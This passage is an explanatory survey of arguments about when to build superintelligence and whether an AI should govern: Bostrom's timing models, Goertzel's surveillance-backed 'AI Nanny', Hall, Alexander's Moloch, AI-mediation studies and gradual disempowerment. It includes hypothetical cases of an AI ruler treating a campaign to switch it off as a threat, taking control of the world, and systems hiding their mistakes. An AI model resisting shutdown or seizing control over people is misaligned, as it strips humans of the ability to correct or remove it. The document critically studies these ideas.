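Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had once praised *Creating Friendly AI*, complained in 2010 that he could find no clear logical argument for what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", according to the extracts in *Ben Goertzel*. Yudkowsky had long expected an AI to leap far beyond human intelligence very quickly. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) makes the narrower criticism that nobody in the early or mid-2000s could reasonably have been so confident of this, because the arguments had large gaps. The speed matters because a slow rise would give people time to find and correct mistakes, though that would not be enough if the systems learned to hide their mistakes or companies ignored them.

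The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had eased one of the old worries, since they understand human values well enough to judge most everyday cases sensibly. Yudkowsky replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to understand what people want, and that the difficulty was making it care. His reply follows from the chess example, but it also means that good judgement in today's systems can do little to reassure him, and critics can fairly ask what evidence would change his mind.

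Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* attacks Yudkowsky for supporting military action to stop AI development, because it could start a nuclear war and kill billions. He accepts some risk of nuclear war because he thinks that superintelligence would leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war probably would leave some. This reasoning depends on his near-certainty about AI, and he was also very sure that there would be a nanowar by 2015, which did not happen.

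Yudkowsky was still making the same demand at the start of 2026, and he doesn't see it as a rejection of technology. In *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on the book's website, he and Soares support nuclear energy and deliberately infecting volunteers to test medicines. They say that people who understand a dangerous invention should be allowed to risk their own lives on it. They even think the coal smoke that made Londoners ill while Britain industrialised was worth it, because the country ended up better off. They make an exception for superintelligence because they expect it to leave no survivors.

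They also favour making people more intelligent, in the hope that cleverer researchers could solve alignment. Yudkowsky had wanted research into raising intelligence in December 2002, though he thought it would need at least $100 million a year and a way around the FDA. Producing those researchers would probably take decades, and the treaty would have to hold until they had finished their work.

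## Nick Bostrom on whether superintelligence should come early

Nick Bostrom has argued since 2002 that there are good reasons to want superintelligence soon, though he was never as committed to speed as Yudkowsky once was. In 2002 he relied mostly on the weakness of treaties and bans, while the case he published in 2026 is based almost entirely on preventing death and disease.

### Superintelligence before nanotechnology

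In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly die out roughly by probability, putting the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and a badly programmed superintelligence fourth. Like Yudkowsky, he feared that someone would release self-copying machines, but he did not predict when. He thought the machines would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them, so humanity would be exposed for some time after their invention.

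Bostrom doubted that governments could get through this period by agreement alone. He shared Vinge's worry that some countries might ignore a ban, and added that others might ask so much for signing that nobody could meet all their demands. An imperfect ban is good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because a little cheating does little harm, but a single breach of a ban on machines that reproduce in the wild could be fatal.

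Bostrom concluded that people probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial value, but they can affect how fast it comes and perhaps what comes before it. He proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, a government might pay for research on vaccines and sensors while trying to delay the spread of biological weapons.

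Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies to speed up. It had its own dangers, but he thought people would have to face them at some point anyway. A superintelligence could advise on policy and speed up work on nanotechnology so much that the defences would soon follow the weapons. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, and some people might think uploading a better route to superintelligence than AI.

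An example with invented numbers shows why the order matters. Suppose a superintelligence has a 20 per cent chance of destroying humanity whenever it arrives, and each year between the first self-copying weapons and a working defence carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. If nanotechnology comes first and the defence takes ten years, humanity has about an 82 per cent chance of surviving those years and an 80 per cent chance of then surviving the superintelligence, or about 65 per cent overall. If superintelligence comes first and shortens the wait for a defence to one year, the overall chance is about 78 per cent (0.80 × 0.98).

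Like Yudkowsky's comparison of odds, the calculation assumes that developing superintelligence sooner would not make it more dangerous. If people used a delay to cut the risk from superintelligence from 20 per cent to less than 4 per cent, it would be better to let nanotechnology come first. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model, based on survey answers, in which faster AI could easily reduce the total risk of extinction, but other plausible estimates reverse the result.

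This is a form of the deadline argument, so it depends heavily on institutional failure. But Bostrom still wanted an international framework for reducing existential risks, and he thought a coalition of states should be ready to force the last holdouts to accept controls on nanotechnology, by a pre-emptive strike if necessary. He also warned that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could use it to set up a repressive world government, which is a reason to improve institutions before superintelligence arrives.

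### The cost of delay in lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with what looks like a far stronger argument for haste. He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ simulated people at a time. If each lives for a century, every century of delay means the loss of 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Counting only biological humans, with ten billion around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

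Bostrom argued that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being, and counts future people fully, should choose safety over faster technological development whenever the two conflict. That goal might seem to make speed matter more than almost anything else, but galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses relatively little. If humanity has a billion years in which to use the stars, a year's delay loses a billionth of what it could achieve. Raising the chance of reaching the stars at all by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of that total, as much as avoiding ten million years of delay.

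This doesn't make every delay worthwhile. A delay that leaves the risk from superintelligence unchanged has costs and no benefit, and one that leaves more time for other dangers to cause a catastrophe may be worse than no delay. Someone who gives future people full weight can still want superintelligence early, but only because it would make humanity more likely to survive, as Bostrom claimed in 2002.

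The ranking changes on a person-affecting view, which gives weight only to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it cuts actual lives short, by about forty years each for the six billion people alive when Bostrom wrote. He thought this would be an enormous disaster, but one roughly on the scale of poverty and disease. Leaving other galaxies unsettled no longer counts as a loss, unless people alive today might live to benefit from settling them.

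In 2003, Bostrom thought technology forecasts were too unreliable to justify putting the chance of a cure for ageing, or of a Singularity, within our lifetimes below about 1 per cent. Existing people could therefore gain enormously, but only if the cure came before they died. Someone who counts future people would gladly accept a ten-million-year delay to lower the risk of catastrophe, but everyone now alive would die during it. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe, and Bostrom did not say which should weigh more.

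Neither calculation involves institutions. Even under the wisest government, people would grow old and the stars' energy would go unused while they waited.

### From hastening superintelligence to policing the world

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeated the argument for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology, but this time acknowledged that it works only if superintelligence would be equally risky whenever it came. He thought that more time to work on what he called the control problem would probably make it safer. He judged that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad from the standpoint of future generations, because it would bring AI sooner. He granted that this could change if the other dangers were very high, and that those who cared only about people alive today had more reason to hurry.

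Bostrom distinguished between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as living beside a volcano, builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. People take a step risk once, when they make a change, such as jumping over a ravine. Badly governed countries with nuclear weapons are a state risk, which is a reason to leave that situation quickly. Creating a superintelligence is mostly a step risk, and it is usually better to take time to prepare for those. Binder (2021) weighed the two kinds of risk against each other in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an AI risk of a few per cent.

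Bostrom gave his most detailed account of institutional failure in his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis". He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asked readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Some people would use it, and no police force today could find them all beforehand.

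According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably cooperate to solve global problems or stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always be willing to cause destruction.

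This is a much fuller criticism of institutions than the 2002 paper's, but the general remedy Bostrom examined was to strengthen them through effective global governance and extremely thorough preventive policing. In one thought experiment, everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. He acknowledged that such powers could support a tyranny and did not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true.

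A reader could accept everything Bostrom wrote about weak institutions and conclude that the world needs better government, not faster AI. His 2002 examples of a "singleton", a world with only one independent decision-maker at the highest level, included a form of each remedy: a democratic world government and a friendly superintelligence. Both would end the rivalry between states. An obvious objection to both is that people who can't be trusted to control a dangerous technology may not be fit to set up a power that nobody could later remove.

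### The operation that might kill the patient

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considered the interests of people alive today, a case he had left open in 2003. He compared them to a patient with severe heart disease. An operation may kill the patient at once, but the disease will kill the patient anyway, and a successful operation would add many healthy years. He rejected the common comparison with Russian roulette because forgoing superintelligence would not keep people safe, since about 170,000 already die every day.

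His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. He assumes that with it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the AI would raise the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the limit drops to 33 per cent.

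Most people who worry about AI would rather wait for it to become safer than never build it, so Bostrom added time to the model. In one example, alignment work cuts the remaining risk by 10 per cent each year, from 20 per cent to 18 and then to 16.2, while people die at a rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Launching now gives each person an 80 per cent chance of surviving. If we wait a year, a person has a 97.5 per cent chance of still being alive and then an 82 per cent chance of surviving the launch, or about 80 per cent overall. The best wait is about eight months.

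In the model, it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *m*₀ is the death rate before the launch, *m*₁ the death rate after it, and *r* the rate at which the AI becomes safer. With the numbers above, this is a little under 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and about a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died by then.

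Bostrom then changed the values in the model. Discounting the future means giving a year of life less weight the later it comes. The figures in the table come from the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and all assume that the risk falls by 10 per cent a year.

| What the model counts | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
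|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With the future discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Also with life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Also with each extra year worth less than the last | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

These are long waits for anyone who thinks the danger is high, but the model probably still overstates the harm of waiting, because it spreads deaths evenly over time when they are concentrated in old age. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8 per cent of the people alive, not the model's 2.5 per cent. If that lower rate rises slowly as the same people grow older, his formula gives a wait of about ten years instead of the eight months he found.

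He also considered when a pause would be most useful, and summed up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expected alignment work to go fastest just after researchers have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, because they could then study the real system. In one version of the model, AGI would normally be five years away and the starting risk is 20 per cent. The best plan is to build it immediately, if possible, and then hold it back for 1.3 years of rapid safety work, launching it 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. If the starting risk is 80 per cent, the best plan is to launch three years after AGI would normally have arrived.

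### Where institutions enter the 2026 paper

The death rate in the main model comes from ordinary life expectancy, so the results would be the same in a perfectly governed world. Bostrom mentions that an aligned superintelligence could advise on world-scale decisions and help prevent wars, which is the steward argument again, but he does not quantify this benefit.

Bostrom comes closest to modelling institutional failure when he supposes that AI just short of AGI makes the world more dangerous, for instance by spreading biological weapons, and doubles the death rate. If AGI were available now, the best pause would shrink from 1.3 years to under seven months at a starting risk of 20 per cent, and from 6.3 years to 2.6 at 80 per cent. He calls the effect fairly modest, although it more than halves the pause in both cases.

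Institutions play a much larger part in Bostrom's discussion of how a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt their armies, or the work might move to secret projects and less cooperative countries. Regulators might demand paperwork that does nothing for safety. A temporary ban might become permanent, and the apparatus needed to enforce it might make the world more totalitarian. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead over rivals to take extra precautions, because such a pause needs no regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that leads are currently only a few months.

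All these failures are plausible, but Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely they are, and they also count against his own advice. Hurrying to AGI and then pausing requires companies or states to stop just when the benefits are closest and their rivals are catching up. If they are too competitive or too badly run to pause now, they may also fail to pause then. Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

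### Replies to the paper

The most frequent complaint in LessWrong replies to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* was about whose interests it counts. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves; they also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. He also objected that a patient decides whether to have an operation, whereas in the model a planner could decide for everyone. Bostrom answered that he didn't think the person-affecting view was correct all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view and was worth studying separately. He added that the analysis could help whoever makes the decision.

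Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, pointed out that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. Habryka agreed, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct.

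Another reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, falling by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch rose from eight months to 11 years, while life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008. By the model's formula, the chance of extinction at launch would fall from about 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. The case for a quick launch therefore depends on giving future people almost no weight.

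One defender of the paper objected that counting all possible future people would make the billions now alive count for almost nothing, which is a serious problem for the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*. But the defender conceded that the case for speed depended largely on the risk from AI being low.

Some readers asked why superintelligence should be the only hope of a much longer life. Bostrom had shown that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence would justify a longer wait, but one critic noted that he never estimated how likely such a breakthrough was. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make delay less harmful. He added that this progress had been slow so far and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as a further reason to put any pause as late as possible.

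The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, accused Bostrom of leaving himself a way to deny responsibility. Bostrom can say that he only calculated what one moral view implies, while politicians and company heads may take the result as advice. Haggstrom doubted that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He was most troubled that Bostrom's paper did not discuss consent, and thought that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds a superintelligence. A surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is clearly a good idea, and billions of people whom superintelligence would affect have never been asked.

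## Ben Goertzel and the idea that AI would govern better

Nick Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence could advise on policy. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later complained about the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", went further and considered letting an AI rule. He set out the fullest version of the steward argument in a 2004 essay, and in 2011 he proposed an "AI Nanny" that would take charge of the planet for up to two centuries.

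### AI Buddha or AI Big Brother

In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) began with much the same fear as Yudkowsky, that molecular assemblers and advanced genetic engineering might one day make it so easy to destroy all life on Earth that somebody would do it. He used "Transcension" for any fundamental change in life and mind that technology brings about, whether sudden, as in a Singularity, or over thousands of years.

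Goertzel thought most of the remedies were inadequate. People would not give up technologies they enjoyed. He had grown up among Marxists but no longer believed that education could perfect human nature. Altering people's brains or genes might make them less destructive, but too many would refuse. Safeguards would need a worldwide police state, and rebels would probably find ways around even that. He recommended AI partly because a small group could build it without first persuading the public. It would then affect everybody, even if most people had mixed or hostile feelings about it.

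That left Goertzel with two kinds of AI to choose between. The "AI Buddha" would repeatedly rewrite itself until it was vastly superintelligent, guided by what he called the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth, which is to maximise happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. The "AI Big Brother", or "Singularity Steward", would be somewhat smarter than people and remain at that level. It would keep the peace, provide for everyone and stop people from inventing anything too dangerous.

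Goertzel included choice because an AI that pursued only happiness and growth would have little reason to keep human beings, who are not especially good at either. But he did not make choice an absolute right. When two beings want incompatible things, his principle favours the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. Suppose people want to keep a forest, and a superintelligence wants the land for computers that would run a million blissful minds. The principle seems to favour the computers, so it would give people little protection against a superintelligence that could produce more happiness and growth than they could.

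Goertzel didn't want to start from majority opinion, because most people believe in God, which he considered ethically undesirable, and at many points in history most people accepted slavery. He thought humanity might overcome such delusions through discussion, but he saw "no evidence that any existing political institution is up to this task". Max More had complained that officials know too little to direct progress, whereas Goertzel complained that institutions can't make people wiser.

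Goertzel thinks a Big Brother would be easier to build because its designers would only have to keep it stable. It would search surveillance data for plots and dangerous research. It might scan brains around the world for thoughts about assemblers or self-modifying AI and, in extreme cases, alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. In return, people might live in small city-states with others who shared their tastes, free from want and violence. The steward and selected scientists would study Transcension slowly and go ahead only if the vast majority of people agreed.

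Goertzel tentatively preferred the Buddha, though he thought it riskier. He proposed to decide later, after experiments with AI systems below human level had shown how minds behave when they modify themselves. If the dangers looked acceptable, people should then build AGI as fast as possible. If not, they should build the steward. He wanted the experiments done "reasonably fast" because people might otherwise get nanotechnology and radical genetic engineering first, though he gave no date for this. His plan was more cautious than Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 because the early hurry applied only to research meant to inform the decision.

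### Who would install the steward

Goertzel recognised that his steward faced a serious political problem, because some power bloc would most likely build it to serve its own interests. He saw two ways to avoid this. The world's political systems might become more rational and ethical, but then people would need a steward much less. Or a small group with good intentions, perhaps scientists or United Nations officials, might build it and put it in charge. Everyone else would then have to trust the group's intentions, as they would have had to trust those of Yudkowsky's engineers.

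Goertzel also suggested a less dictatorial steward, the "Global Brain Mindplex". In it, an AI would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into better ones and send the results back for people to think about again. He hoped it would help with "the creation of rational and ethically positive social institutions", which he said people had failed to create on their own.

Goertzel thought a Transcension would have better odds if more people accepted it, and that more would accept it if they could carry on living as they do now. But he doubted that anyone could guarantee this. He saw the options as lying, persuading people that the rewards justified the risk, or going ahead against most people's will. He chose persuasion, and was hopeful because people have eventually embraced nearly every technology. But they have usually done so after watching others use it safely, which they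 could not do with a superintelligence that transformed the whole world at once. He didn't say what should happen if people heard the case and still refused.

Bill Hibbard, who had clashed with Yudkowsky over regulation, wanted a democratic process to settle such questions. Goertzel wasn't sure that was best, but he didn't want one person or a tiny team to decide either. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) called for a broad political movement to regulate the motives of intelligent machines. He argued that the social contract had been moving towards equality, and that such machines threatened to reverse this by ending the roughly equal distribution of intelligence. This is a difficulty for any steward, since voters can hold a minister to account partly because the minister is not much cleverer than they are.

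### The AI Nanny

By 2011 Goertzel had moved "gradually and reluctantly" towards something like Big Brother. *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) described a "mildly superhuman" system, meaning one as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems everywhere, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, buildings and self-driving cars. Its tasks would be to help abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death, and to prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to do its work.

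The AI's programming would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals, raising its own intelligence quickly, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would have to keep an open mind when thoughtful people told it that it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel thought existing institutions could not do this job. Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up only selected dangerous technologies, but Goertzel did not see who would enforce the limits, since regulatory agencies were "notoriously slow-paced and unsophisticated". If the United States stopped developing AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, he expected China and Russia to take advantage rather than follow suit. Meanwhile, small groups could do more and more damage with less money and skill. He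 asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists working with terrorists.

Goertzel proposed building one AI quickly to slow down the others. He believed that a Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that stayed friendly while it improved itself. People could therefore build the Nanny first and have it prevent anyone from attempting such a superintelligence until they knew how to do it well.

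The plan fails if a reckless developer builds a self-improving AI before the Nanny is working, and both projects would need many of the same breakthroughs. Suppose both sides reach human-level AI in the same year. If the careful team then needs five years to set the Nanny's goals and connect its surveillance network, while a careless rival needs two years to let its system improve itself, the rival finishes three years earlier. Any discovery the careful team publishes also helps the rival. One reader of the article similarly objected that Goertzel would probably not finish in time because several human-level AIs would appear at once, some of them warlike.

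Goertzel called the article a "call to brains" rather than a call to arms, and mainly wanted people to consider the idea and look for better ones. He thought an effort like the Manhattan Project might produce a Nanny in a couple of decades. His journal article of the following year, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considered a Nanny that would prevent a Singularity forever. Such a Nanny would be a permanent ruler, which is hard to reconcile with his comparison to someone who looks after children until they grow up.

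According to *Nanny AI*, the most important technical objection came from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, who argued that anyone who wanted to program a safe Nanny would have to solve most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger claim that a Nanny would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. Designers of a system that does not radically rewrite itself avoid the problem of keeping its goals intact through the rewriting.

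Goertzel was right about that, but the designers would still have to tell the machine what counts as a dangerous technology, a strong majority or a reasonable complaint. A machine told to stop threats to its work might well treat a campaign to switch it off as one. Goertzel admitted that nobody could specify the machine's goals perfectly, and he answered only "Oops" when he considered what would happen if someone noticed a fatal flaw just after the launch. He also admitted that the machine might misinterpret even the instruction to listen to criticism.

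Goertzel had in mind an AI with explicitly written goals, like his own OpenCog. He conceded that it might be harder to turn an AI into a Nanny if its designers had a weak understanding of how it represented the world, as today's AI companies do.

The political objection is at least as serious. Either one party would have to impose the Nanny on everyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate far more closely than they do. Goertzel expected cooperation to become easier once leaders saw how great the risks were. But governments that could agree on a common ruler could probably also agree to the much smaller step of inspecting one another's laboratories. If they could not agree, the Nanny's builders might secretly program it to obey them. Goertzel countered that rivals who suspected this might capture the developers and torture them for the password. He also thought an open,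 international and democratic project would reduce the danger.

Goertzel said he hated bosses and bureaucracies but thought that armed gangs would take over without governments, and he saw the Nanny as a similarly odious necessity. The comparison is fair up to a point, but people have got rid of many bad governments, and they could not get rid of a Nanny that was working as designed.

### Machines with better morals than ours

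J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology, argued in *Ethics for Machines* (2000) that people could build machines morally superior to themselves, and had a duty to do so if they could. He wrote that science had transformed the world in the twentieth century, while ethics had barely changed and governments had killed millions of their own people.

Hall regarded the American government as already a machine, in which officials establish the facts and carry out the decision but a system of rules determines what the decision is. He pointed out that individuals such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao had controlled the most murderous governments, while the liberal democracies, which ran more automatically, had been much less evil. This is a good reason to prefer rules to the whims of one man. But democracies also have elections, courts and newspapers, through which people can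 object to what the rules produce, and the comparison supports those checks at least as well as it supports automation.

Josh Hall thought moral codes had evolved because societies prospered when their members followed rules that went against their immediate interests. He concluded that machines with a stronger moral sense would make society stronger as well as kinder. In *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, the AI developer Peter Voss complained that Hall never clearly defined or justified his underlying goal of "group dynamism". The complaint has force, because an empire can be very dynamic while it enslaves its neighbours.

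In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his book *Beyond AI*, Hall gave reasons to expect AIs to behave well. An AI that might live forever could be caught long after committing a crime. Designers could leave out sexual jealousy and the deference to authority that led volunteers in Stanley Milgram's experiments to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks when a scientist told them to. Human honesty, by contrast, can depend on trivial things. Psychologists at Newcastle University collected nearly three times as much money for their department's coffee when they put a picture of eyes above the price list as when they put up a picture of flowers.

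His main argument was that people have become better mostly because they have become smarter, so machines that understand more should be better still. He noted that criminality falls as IQ rises. But that correlation is among human beings, who share most of their instincts, so it reveals little about a mind without them. Skill can also serve any goal. For example, a chess program with its scores reversed would use the same skill to lose.

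Hall expected companies to build aggressive, selfish AIs alongside his virtuous machines, and armies to build AIs with "different but equally disturbing motivations". He thought somebody would almost certainly build a superhuman psychopath within about two decades. This is a problem for anyone who wants AI because human institutions are bad, since the same institutions will decide what the AI is like. Hall gave no reason to think they will build better AIs if they hurry. The duty he described was to build moral machines, and he observed that there had been virtually no research into how to do it.

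### Moloch and the gardener

Goertzel criticizes regulators as slow and Hall criticizes lawmakers as dishonest, but in *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander (2014), the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, described a failure that would occur even if everyone in charge were clever and kind. The failure is competition that makes everyone worse off and that no participant can stop. Alexander called it Moloch, after the ancient god of child sacrifice in a poem by Allen Ginsberg.

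When several competitors want the same thing, such as profit, one of them may find a way to get more of it by sacrificing something else they all value, such as decent wages. The others must then copy the first or go out of business. Once they have all copied it, nobody has an advantage, but the decent wages are gone. Arms races work the same way. Alexander wrote that large countries spend between 5 and 30 per cent of their budgets on defence, and that they would be equally safe if they all spent half as much, but none dares to cut first.

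Governments can break such traps by punishing rule-breakers. But politicians compete too. Alexander noted that only 9 per cent of Americans liked Congress, while 62 per cent of those who could identify their own representative approved of them. Each member of Congress keeps the job by pleasing one district, even at the expense of the country. Yudkowsky later diagnosed the problem similarly in *Inadequate Equilibria*.

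Alexander thought technology would make the traps worse. A coffee plantation has to treat its workers well enough to keep them, but only until someone invents a robot that picks coffee. He considered whether a monarch, who has already won every competition, might escape them. Several of his readers pointed out that real monarchs have to keep their generals and officials loyal. Alexander himself objected that a well-ordered country would still have to compete with ruthless ones. The only lasting solution he saw was a superintelligence that shared human values and was strong enough to suppress all competition. He called it a "Gardener" for the entire universe.

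Alexander's essay gives the best reason for wanting a steward, because it explains why cleverer politicians would not be enough. But it is a poor argument for haste. Competition to build AI is itself one of the traps he describes, because the laboratory that sacrifices the most caution has the best chance of finishing first. Alexander warned that a superintelligence with some arbitrary goal would be the ultimate trap, and he did not ask anyone to speed up. His reasoning supports a single coordinated project or an enforceable agreement to go slowly.

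Alexander may also have made the traps look harder to escape than they are. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that he is too pessimistic about cooperation, and that its prospects improve if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. Scientists, for example, have career reasons to publish striking but unreliable results, yet many have worked together to raise statistical standards. Alexander shows how a trap works, but an advocate of an AI steward would also have to show that people can't escape the important ones by ordinary means.

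### What AI has done for public decisions

Goertzel, Hall and Alexander wrote before anyone could test much of this. Researchers have since begun to study whether AI helps people govern themselves, and the best-known experiment resembles a very small Global Brain Mindplex.

Public decisions can be slow. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and others debated whether the old rules were unfair to the elderly or neglected urgent cases, and agreed on a formula that weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

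The experiment tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts statements, for instance 32, that might express what the group has in common. Another predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the winners. The members then choose one and criticise it, and the machine uses their criticisms to write a new set of statements for a final vote. The procedure takes about 15 minutes.

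In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator with 5,734 participants. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Group members' views often converged after the discussion. The same results held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the British population.

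According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), the researchers ran the experiment in April and May 2023 with a version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. AI has improved greatly since then, so a newer model would presumably write better statements, but that would do little to address the experiment's main limits. The model searches for a statement that people will endorse, which may not be true or practical. The groups were also small, and they were looking for agreement, not making decisions that anyone would have to carry out. In a real dispute over where to build a prison, people could lose their houses, jobs or elections.

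Somebody also has to decide what a fair compromise is. An earlier system by some of the same researchers tried different formulas. If five people score one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1, and all give another statement a 6, the first wins by 37 to 30 when the scores are added up, but the second wins by 6 to 1 when only the least satisfied person's score counts. Both are respectable ideas of fairness, and no amount of intelligence will show that one of them is correct. In the 2024 experiment the machine represented majorities and minorities in proportion at first, but gave minorities extra weight after the round of criticism. Whoever controls the voting rule has considerable power, since designers can, as Tessler and colleagues point out, adjust it to amplify minorities on purpose.

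*Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but people still need time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save people much effort, but it would also move AI from helping people discuss politics towards doing it for them.

Other results are similarly mixed. In a 2025 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those who could consult an advanced language model were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than those with a weaker model that gave no forecasts. A model that the researchers had instructed to be overconfident also helped, which suggests that users gained from something besides good advice. When the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant in late 2024, they reported saving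 an average of 26 minutes a day. But an evaluation of the same software at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved made the department more productive.

Public opinion is hard to interpret. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51 per cent of Europeans favoured replacing some members of their national parliament with an algorithm. Support reached 66 per cent in Spain, while 69 per cent of people in Britain were opposed. Those in favour were probably moved as much by contempt for politicians as by confidence in machines. Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch found that 1,850 people they questioned in Germany were less willing to join a public discussion if AI would help to run it, and expected the discussion to be worse. However, these people were reacting to a description, whereas people who used the Habermas Machine liked what it wrote.

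These studies are decent evidence that AI can help institutions, but not that it should replace them, because people could ignore the AI in every study. To support the steward argument, someone would have to compare governments with an AI that made and enforced decisions, and see what it did when people objected. The studies give even less support to building superintelligence sooner. A mediator built on a far weaker model than today's already works, so a government that wants its benefits can use one now.

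### What happens when governments no longer need people

Jan Kulveit, who had criticised Bostrom's comparison with surgery, wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with five colleagues. The paper argues that AI could weaken institutions without anyone seizing power. They think economies and states serve people partly because they need people. A government depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it can't ignore them completely. If AI does the work, produces the revenue and runs the army, people lose this influence over the government even though every law and election remains in place.

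They also argued that losses in one area would make losses in the others harder to resist. Companies that no longer employ many people could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, while AI produced more and more of the news and culture that people might have used to organise against it. This could happen without any individual AI being hostile. On this view, even competent automated government is dangerous, because people would hand over more to it each time it did well.

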